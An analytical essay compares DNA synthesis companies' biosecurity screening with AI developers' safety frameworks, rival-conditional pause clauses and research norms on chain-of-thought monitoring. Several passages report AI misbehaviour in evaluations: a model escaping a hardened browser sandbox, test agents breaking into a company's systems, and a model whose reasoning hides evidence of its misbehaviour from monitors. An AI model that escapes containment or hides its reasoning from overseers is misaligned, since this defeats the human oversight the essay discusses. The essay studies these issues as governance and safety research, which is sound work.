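Companies that make DNA to order compete on price and speed, unlike nuclear utilities, which could share safety lessons because they seldom competed for customers. Even so, the largest DNA companies have checked orders for dangerous genes since the 2000s, at their own expense and with no general law requiring it. Many of them now want a law that would make their rivals do the same.

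### What the companies sell and what they check

A researcher who needs a gene enters its sequence on a supplier's website, pays, and receives the DNA by express mail. In 2010, *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology reported that about 50 companies sold gene-length DNA, most of them in the United States, Germany and China. Scientists use this DNA to study cells and to develop vaccines and medicines.

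The same product could help someone build a virus. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York reported making infectious poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without starting from a live virus. Four years later, a reporter for The Guardian had a small piece of smallpox DNA, harmless by itself, delivered to a house in London. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, think suppliers probably took this story as a warning that misuse of one company's DNA would damage them all. Utilities faced the same kind of shared risk after Three Mile Island.

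To screen an order, a company checks who the customer is and uses software to compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, a biologist judges whether the sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. In July 2009, a Japanese government laboratory ordered part of the genome of a newly discovered hemorrhagic fever virus from Blue Heron, an American supplier that was among the first to screen. Blue Heron reviewed the order, decided it was legitimate and filled it. By 2010 its reviewers had seen many pathogen sequences but had found no customers with malicious intent. That could mean screening deters such people or that hardly any had tried, so a supplier cannot easily show what its spending on screening has achieved.

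Most of the cost of screening is expert time. Maurer (2017), in *The New Self-Governance*, reports that one early standard had PhD biologists study some orders for up to two hours, when the average order cost $10,000. If a biologist's time costs $100 an hour (an invented figure), a two-hour review adds 2 percent to the cost of a $10,000 order. If the price of that order falls to $1,000 and the review takes just as long, it adds 20 percent. Companies and others who answered a government consultation in 2020 said that DNA had become steadily cheaper but experts had not, so screening took up a growing share of the total cost.

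### A cheap standard against a strict one

Seven suppliers formed a consortium in 2006 to align their screening, but it relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive. In April 2007, five German companies founded another, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB). Its members agreed not to compete on biosecurity and drafted a code of conduct. Software would compare each order with GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, and an expert would examine the closest match. If the match was worrying, the company would investigate the customer before filling the order.

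In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, GENEART of Germany and DNA2.0 of California, proposed a cheaper standard. Software would check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, which the companies would update, and no expert would review the results. This would be faster but less thorough. Nature wrote that a "standards war" was brewing. Maurer, a Berkeley lawyer who helped write the IASB code, warned that one company with a lower standard could drag down the whole industry, according to a Nature report excerpted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Keeping genes out of terrorists’ hands*.

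GENEART and DNA2.0 dropped the proposal by September, after critics pointed out that it was weaker than what many suppliers were already doing. In early November the IASB finalized its code at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All five members adopted it, and Generay Biotech of Shanghai soon did too. GENEART and Blue Heron did not, although both said their own screening hardly differed from it. They objected that the code left technical details to a group of experts who would not answer to the companies. Lok's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* quotes John Mulligan of Blue Heron as saying that the companies might sign different documents but "it's going to come to the same thing."

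Two weeks later, GENEART, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol was almost identical in substance to the IASB code, and the largest suppliers had now agreed to require human review too. But they kept control of the standard. The IASB had let any interested company help draft its code, whereas the IGSC's founders wrote theirs in secret, and smaller companies worried that they would have no say in later changes.

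### Why the cheap standard lost

Maurer argues that the companies agreed to screen mainly because their biggest customers wanted it. DNA suppliers have high fixed costs and thin profit margins, so they cannot afford to lose large buyers. In a hypothetical market, customers buy $100 million of DNA a year, and a supplier needs $10 million in orders to cover its fixed costs. If customers who spend $92 million insist on screening, the other $8 million cannot support even one supplier that refuses to screen. Even customers who don't care about screening then have to buy screened DNA.

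The pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca did require its suppliers to screen. Maurer thinks two Chinese companies adopted the IASB code to keep access to buyers like AstraZeneca. In the two-firm example, such customers reduce the payoff to a firm that cuts corners alone. *Double-Edged DNA* argued that screening was too cheap for a supplier to gain much by skipping it, so it was not a prisoner's dilemma.

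The companies probably settled on the stricter standard because of public criticism more than customer pressure. AstraZeneca attended the meeting in Cambridge but, by Maurer's own account, carefully avoided endorsing any particular level of effort. Many suppliers already employed human reviewers, so critics could describe the automated proposal as a step backwards. The two largest companies presumably proposed it because they saw an advantage in cheaper screening, which suggests that *Double-Edged DNA* was too optimistic about the incentives.

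The companies also gave up little by agreeing. Only about 1 percent of the market involved pathogen sequences, and they could still fill most of those orders after a review. By contrast, an AI developer that slows down would have to hold back its main product.

The American government then published weaker draft guidance in late November 2009. It relied on an automated comparison with a narrower set of pathogens, and Maurer says the big American suppliers had lobbied heavily for it. Executives began to argue that their companies were already doing more than the government wanted, and talks about stricter private standards essentially stopped. The final guidance, published in 2010, was still voluntary and kept the same basic method. The IGSC kept human review, so the companies' standards stayed above the government's, but the official guidance had removed a reason to go further.

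### How the IGSC works

The IGSC protocol has members screen every gene order and every customer, keep records for eight years, refuse suspicious orders and report them to the authorities, and follow the relevant laws. A human expert who reviews a match can accept the order, reject it, or accept it only after further checks on the customer. Members later built a shared database of sequences from regulated pathogens. They must update it every year, and they supply such sequences only to legitimate laboratories. The IGSC revised the protocol in 2017 and again in 2024, to match new government guidance.

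According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), the IGSC had grown to 23 members by 2022. To join, a company had to show that it could screen orders, but the IGSC did not require it to pass another test later. The IASB had considered sending its members fake orders to check whether they screened them, which would have been closer to an INPO inspection.

The consortium's five founders put their combined share of the world's gene synthesis capacity at about 80 percent, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009). A 2018 consortium release carried by SynBioBeta gave the same figure. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) said only that members had the majority of capacity. These are mostly the industry's own estimates, so they cannot show a precise trend, but they suggest that the consortium's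 share has not grown much even though it has several times as many members.

### The companies outside

The IGSC's share of capacity overstates screening coverage. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that can be identified from public information. Some of the others may screen without saying so, but researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by their suppliers. Zakaria and colleagues think many suppliers don't screen because they lack the money or work in countries with no policy on it, rather than because they oppose it.

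Suppliers that don't screen can charge less and deliver faster, free riding on the companies that do. Maurer's argument about big customers also weakens as entering the business gets cheaper. If a supplier in the example needed only $2 million in orders instead of $10 million, the $8 million from indifferent customers could support four suppliers that didn't screen.

This matters more for DNA than it did for chemicals. If companies responsible for 80 percent of an industry's pollution cut their share by half, the total falls by 40 percent even if the others change nothing. But someone planning an attack needs only one careless supplier. In Schelling's terms, the IGSC's members are closer to the whalers than to the ship owners with their lighthouse, although, unlike the whalers, they can still protect their own reputations.

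IGSC membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. Zakaria and colleagues describe an independent test of 38 suppliers, 13 of them IGSC members. Nearly all shipped material they should have questioned, and the members did hardly better than the rest. The test looked at only one kind of weakness, so members' screening may still catch cruder attempts.

Part of the problem is that firms disagree about what counts as dangerous. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) notes that companies draw up their own lists of worrying sequences, so two careful suppliers can reach different decisions on the same order. An IGSC working group has developed a prototype set of test sequences, but *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* explains that screening accuracy is hard to measure while definitions of risk are ambiguous.

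Publishing screening results creates another difficulty. A public ranking of suppliers would help customers reward careful companies, but it would also show attackers which suppliers to target. An inspector can avoid this by giving detailed results only to the suppliers and the government. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out related goals for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio, which wants policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. It also wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

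### Why companies asked for a law

DNA synthesis firms first became interested in regulation partly to protect themselves. In 2004, Congress made it a serious crime to synthesize smallpox virus without permission, and defined the virus so broadly that the law arguably covered the strain used in the vaccine. Suppliers feared that they could help commit a felony just by filling an order. The companies that formed the 2006 consortium wanted to lobby for clear, sensible rules before an accident or attack led to worse ones.

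The firms also had a competitive reason to want screening required by law. A supplier that screens when its rivals don't has to charge more than they do or accept a lower profit. A law requiring every supplier to screen spreads the cost across the market, so none loses customers to a rival by screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) reports that the preamble to the latest US federal policy acknowledges that responsible companies have to compete with others that skip safeguards.

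The suppliers Twist and Ginkgo have endorsed bills on screening (Mehta and Hopkins, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026). In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. The other signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The AI executives were asking for rules on another industry, which burden them much less than rules on their own industry would.

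Large suppliers may also hope that regulation will burden small competitors, who have fewer staff to handle it. To reduce this risk, Mehta and Hopkins recommend public technical standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that a small supplier need not build its own system. Free screening software already exists, which lowers the cost of entry, although someone still has to review the matches. The companies' motives are probably mixed, but the regulation they want can still be good policy if it makes careless suppliers screen and leaves small, careful ones in business.

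### American, British and European rules in 2026

The United States first tried to use its research budget to promote screening, much as NIH had used its funding to regulate recombinant DNA research. A framework published in 2024 would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that said they screened orders. In May 2025, shortly after the framework was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. They released the replacement on November 5, 2026, 15 months after that deadline.

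| | Who has to comply | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **US national policy** | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, who must buy from certified suppliers | Issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 |
| **US Senate bill S. 3741** | All suppliers selling to American customers | Before Congress |
| **UK guidance** | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Published in October 2024 |
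| **EU Biotech Act** | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5 percent of annual global revenue | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |

The new American policy replaces suppliers' own assurances about their screening with government checks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of worrying sequences, verify screening systems and test suppliers. A funding recipient who breaks the rules can lose federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy also covers benchtop machines, which let laboratories make their own DNA. New machines will have to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorized.

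*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who calls the change real progress but is unsure that NIST will get enough money to do all this work quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules do not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but does not require it.

Privately funded buyers are also exempt. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026) cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens receives no federal money. A supplier that sells only to privately funded buyers can therefore save money by not screening. According to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, the Senate bill that Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026 would close this gap and add audits and test orders.

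Foreign suppliers would also have a strong reason to comply with an American law. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. China has no national screening policy, but two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, have joined the IGSC. Suppliers that do not need American or European customers would remain outside the rules unless their own governments acted.

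## AI companies' published safety policies and their clauses about rivals

The DNA suppliers in the IGSC wrote a shared protocol, but each AI developer has written its own safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards it will apply at which level of AI capability. A company can write, follow or change its framework without asking anyone else. Several companies have nevertheless included clauses on what they will do if their rivals are less careful or more careful than they are.

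### From a test result to a halt

In its safety framework, a company names abilities that could do great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold for each, the level at which the ability becomes dangerous. It then tests its models against these thresholds. The framework also lists the safeguards a model needs once it crosses a threshold, and what the company will do if those safeguards are not ready.

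OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches the High threshold must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, since it could be dangerous even inside the company. A group of senior staff reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision.

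OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI says it will then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It first had to apply this rule in August 2026, to a model called Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
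|---|---|
| **August 7** | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra |
| **August 18** | Reported a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| **August 28** | Restarted a large training run it had paused |
| **September 1** | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
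| **September 3** | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark of known software flaws, but those flaws might have appeared in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra also found and used two undisclosed ones. In a separate assessment led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that tried to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 percent for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

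Agents in one of OpenAI's cyber tests had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both this break-in and the framework. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as what it monitored.

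OpenAI, a leading developer, slowed down at some expense without waiting for any rival to do the same. But OpenAI itself ran the tests, wrote the standard for the safeguards and judged that Astra met it, all within four weeks of its first warning. Some of Astra's training continued under stricter controls in the meantime. OpenAI had already judged the safeguards sufficient when it formally rated the model Critical. In 2025, AI Lab Watch had complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI generally did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A rival reading the framework in July 2026 could have predicted that OpenAI would do something about a model like Astra, but not whether the delay would last a month or a year.

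### How the form spread

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these safety policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also released detailed policies before the Seoul summit of May 2024. At the summit, 16 companies made safety commitments that included publishing a safety policy, and four more companies joined later.

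By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Three of these are Chinese, and no Chinese company was among the twelve. IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents.

Governments have since made publishing such policies a legal requirement. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Companies that can be penalized for breaking their own rules have a reason to promise less. OpenAI now keeps a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the baseline legal requirements. Anthropic also addresses the legal definition of "catastrophic risk" in separate documents and uses the phrase in its plain meaning in its own policy, so the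 phrase can cover different dangers in different Anthropic documents.

### Shared words, different meanings

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks and counts how many contain each common element.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|
| **Safeguards on deployed models** | 12 |
| **Oversight of whether the company follows the policy** | 12 |
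| **A process for updating the policy** | 12 |
| **Protection of model weights (trained parameters) from theft** | 11 |
| **Capability thresholds** | 9 |
| **A schedule for testing** | 9 |
| **Conditions for halting deployment** | 9 |
| **Conditions for halting development** | 8 |
| **Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities** | 7 |

All twelve companies describe safeguards and say how they may change their policies, but four have no conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI are among the four, though both have conditions for halting deployment. This matters for a slowdown because a company that only delays its releases can keep training more powerful models in private.

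Even when companies use the same word, they may mean different things by it. Microsoft would rate a model Critical if it could guide someone with no scientific education through making a known biological weapon. OpenAI would rate the same model High, because its Critical level is for models that help experts create new threats or that can make a weapon without human help. Google DeepMind calls all of its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and Meta uses "critical" for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. If these four companies agreed to stop at "Critical", each would stop at a different point.

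The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. For its High biological threshold, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold for new weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The same model could look like a larger advance over the 2021 baseline than over the 2023 one.

The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds is easier to quantify for recursive self-improvement. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or at a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part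 to automated research. If AI tripled the speed of progress at both companies, Anthropic would have passed its threshold, while OpenAI could still be well short of the fivefold speedup in its own.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much, leaving overall progress constant. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

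Because the companies publish these definitions, outsiders can at least see where they differ. The two developers in the earlier example defined AI doing "most of the work" differently, and they discovered this only after one of them had stopped.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how good practices could spread without an agreement. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice X to tell the companies they rejected that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, "other companies become much more interested in X" in nearly every case. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares this "Race to the Top" to Adam Smith's invisible hand and considers it a powerful counterweight to a race to the bottom, which he accepts is "very real".

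In the original prisoner's dilemma, a firm's payoff is 2 higher if it races than if it holds back, whatever its rival does. Suppose that when only one firm holds back, recruits and customers worth 3 move to it from the firm that races. The lone racer's payoff falls from 7 to 4, and the lone restrainer's rises from 0 to 3. Holding back is now better whether the rival holds back (5 against 4) or races (3 against 2), so both firms do it without having to trust each other. But if the recruits and customers are worth only 1, racing is still better in both cases (6 against 5 and 2 against 1).

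The mechanism should therefore work well for practices that require little sacrifice compared with the goodwill they bring, which probably include publishing a safety report. Giving up months of progress on a main product is a much larger sacrifice, and a company would need an unusual number of idealistic recruits to make up for it.

Recruits must also be able to tell good practices from imitations. Responsible Care gave clean and dirty chemical companies the same label, and an AI company could publish a framework that looks much like Anthropic's but commits it to less. Job candidates in AI are better informed than most people who live near a chemical plant, and some will read the details, but they cannot easily check what a company does in its own data centers.

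Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence over its rivals if it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He also proposes legislation to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, which suggests he doesn't expect the race to the top to slow AI by itself.

### What companies copied and what they dropped

There is good evidence that companies copy one another's frameworks. In October 2024, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to introduce two types of report, one on what a model can do and one on whether its safeguards are adequate. Six months later OpenAI adopted both, noting in its framework that this "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". OpenAI also credited Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for which dangers to track.

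These cases show that companies learn from their rivals, but not that pressure from recruits or customers caused them to. OpenAI may have just thought the reports were a good idea. Competition alone did not spread the frameworks either, since nine of the twelve companies published theirs only after the Seoul summit. Anthropic probably made the governments' request easier to meet, because it had already shown that a company could write such a policy and stay in business.

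Companies have also weakened their policies. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers covered by its framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would address the problem through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, covered harmful manipulation at the end of 2025.

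Anthropic's changelog lists several changes that made its policy easier to follow. In 2024, the company began requiring a full assessment every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had led staff to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before reaching the level below. That May, it stopped requiring its current security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees who could steal a model did not much affect the risk. These explanations are plausible, and Anthropic also made some rules stricter, for example by adding a threshold for AI research in 2024. But a company that wants to relax a rule can usually find a technical reason, and outsiders have difficulty judging whether that reason is sound.

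A framework also depends on the people who carry it out. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### OpenAI's charter and its clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains an early promise to stop competing with a rival project and start helping it. The promise applies if the rival is safety-conscious, shares OpenAI's values, and comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

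If every developer kept such a promise, the race would end with the others joining the leader. That should reduce the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader takes fewer precautions when another team is close behind. But the promise applies to OpenAI only if it is behind. In a close race, two companies could each believe they were ahead, and neither would have to stop. OpenAI would also have to decide that a competitor shared its values, which may be hard when that competitor is trying to hire its staff.

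The 2025 framework deals with the opposite case, a rival that is careless. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes that it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". Its reason is that the rival would already have raised the risk to the world, so OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to reduce it. OpenAI sets these conditions:

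- It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep safeguards that are "more protective" than the rival's, and give evidence of this.

OpenAI's clause allows only a limited reduction in safeguards, and a rumor is not enough to justify one. If every developer had the same clause and followed it, none could be the first to lower its safeguards. But suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, everyone is at 8, and a newcomer without such a clause releases a dangerous model at 2. The others may then drop to just above 2 if they judge that this adds little to the existing danger. Each company can make that judgment about its own model, even if all of them together add a great deal of danger.

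OpenAI's clause about rivals might discourage a newcomer from cutting corners, because the newcomer would gain less if everyone else could then do the same. But the threat is weak, because OpenAI says only that it could respond, and a newcomer may care more about catching up than about keeping a temporary advantage. OpenAI does not cite the clause in its accounts of how it handled Astra.

OpenAI's advisory group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether an OpenAI model's safeguards are sufficient. Because this is part of the ordinary review, OpenAI could let a rival's carelessness influence a decision without announcing an adjustment.

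Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is vaguer. It recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, on the grounds that they do society little good unless all the relevant developers apply them. It adds that Google DeepMind's own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. This condition could encourage mutual restraint if rivals knew what they had to do to secure Google's cooperation. But the framework doesn't define "similar" or set a minimum that Google will keep to regardless, so rivals have little to respond to and Google is free to back out.

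### Anthropic's revised promise to pause

Anthropic's early policy applied regardless of what its rivals did. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that its system of safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

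In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise. Its current policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally." It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this had not yet happened. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help.

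In an appendix, Anthropic promises to act in three situations. A "highly capable" model here is one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will** | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
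| **All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can strongly argue that the risk is contained** | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction |
| **A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promise to copy a better safeguard puts the race to the top in writing, but it has the same limit, because Anthropic does not promise to delay development to do so. The most important case missing from the table is a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation that makes developers afraid to slow down. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table does not cover, but does not promise to.

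Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the change as a broken promise, and that some had stopped believing in any laboratory's safety commitments. He asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" A company known for caution had told its rivals that it would not necessarily wait for its safeguards, which could make them think it less likely that any company will hold back.

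However, a conditional promise can produce more restraint than an unconditional one, as long as the rival can see the condition, knows how to meet it and believes the promise. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a rival does best by racing against a firm that always holds back. If the firm is bound to match the rival's choice, the rival does best by holding back.

Anthropic's conditions are hard to meet. They require strong evidence about every competitor with highly capable models. If there were three such competitors and Anthropic were 90 percent sure of each, judging them independently, it would be only 73 percent sure of all three. Anthropic also does not define a strong argument for safety, and it admits that companies may have very different views of good risk assessment. If every developer adopted the same rule and waited for evidence that the others were safe, none would be required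 to go first.

In its policy, Anthropic also promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see each section in full, apart from redactions made for legal reasons. Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company, and will ask for a public assessment. These reports and reviews would give competitors better evidence of what Anthropic is doing, though Anthropic would need similar evidence from them before its promise to match their safeguards applied.

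Anthropic has also made it harder to justify going ahead by pointing to its rivals. If it judges that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and goes ahead partly because others pose the risk anyway, it must explain in the report how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to push for regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors. This is a stricter check than the chief executive's approval, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

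The policy would do more for mutual restraint if other developers made matching promises with the same trigger. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, moves toward this by proposing a starting point for shared safety standards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up. Participating laboratories would still need a common way to measure each step, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not yet have a common measure even for the speed of their own research.

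## Agreements among researchers at rival AI labs

People at rival AI companies have cooperated on matters that were narrower than a shared safety standard and did not require any company to slow down. In 2025, researchers at several companies asked the industry to keep AI reasoning readable, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. In December 2026, the two companies issued a joint statement on weaknesses they had found in cryptography.

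### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Before answering a hard question, most leading AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which is called a chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to the notes someone might jot down while doing a hard math problem. The model works out one step, writes down the result and reads it back before going on. A second AI system can read this text and flag signs of misbehavior, often before the model has done any harm.

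In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues asked developers in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* to protect their ability to monitor models' chains of thought. Of the paper's 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, and one each at Meta and Amazon. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but nobody from Elon Musk's xAI or a Chinese developer. The authors spoke for themselves, so the paper did not commit their employers to anything.

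The paper gives two reasons to expect useful information in a chain of thought. On hard tasks, current models need to write out their reasoning, because they can do only a limited amount of computation in a single step. On easier tasks they don't need to, but they tend to do it anyway. The first reason is the better basis for safety, because a model can't stop writing out reasoning that it needs, and the worst kinds of misbehavior would probably take a lot of planning.

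Korbak and colleagues asked developers to do three things:

- Develop good tests of monitorability, which here means how well a monitor can catch misbehavior by reading the chain of thought.
- Publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.
- Take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Under their recommendations, a company could still choose a design with unreadable reasoning, as long as it weighed the decision and documented it on release. It could also accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a much better-behaved model. They did not ask developers for an unconditional promise to preserve monitorability because they worried that such a promise might rule out better safety methods.

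This flexibility makes technical sense, but it weakens the norm. Researchers can easily criticize a company that publishes no results, but they can't as easily say when a company has given up too much, because the paper sets no minimum.

### What a company gains by giving it up

On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique had improved the model's performance but made less of its thinking visible. Other developers could gain from the same technique, and each has less reason to avoid it once a rival uses it.

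Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a technique is worth 3 to a company. Adopting it means losing the ability to read the model's reasoning, which prevents accidents and is worth 2 to the company and 4 to everyone else. The company gains 1 by adopting the technique, but the company and everyone else together lose 3. Disapproval from staff, customers or regulators would have to harm the company by more than 1 to change its decision.

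A company's models can also become harder to monitor without the company choosing it. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, measured how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their chain of thought contains. Both abilities make monitoring harder. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training, were also better at reasoning without writing. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. Later training could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Wang and colleagues call these measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

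This limits what a norm can do. Researchers can object when a company chooses an opaque design, but every developer wants its models to predict text better. If that improvement makes their reasoning less readable, developers may have to slow capability growth to preserve readability, which is a much bigger request than the one in the 2025 paper.

Developers may be able to restore some of the monitorability that models have lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to be monitorable worked even on those that had become harder to monitor, but leaves open how well the improvement would survive further training. If the improvement lasts, researchers could ask companies to restore monitorability whenever it falls, which would be a clearer rule than asking them to consider it.

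### OpenAI's disclosures about Astra

OpenAI has done much of what the paper recommended. It published a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the data so that others could use the tests. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper on these tests, found that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that reading their reasoning worked better than watching their actions alone.

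OpenAI disclosed in Astra's system card, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes, that the model's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehavior than those of earlier models. OpenAI had therefore run the tests and published an unwelcome result, as the paper recommended, but it still released the model.

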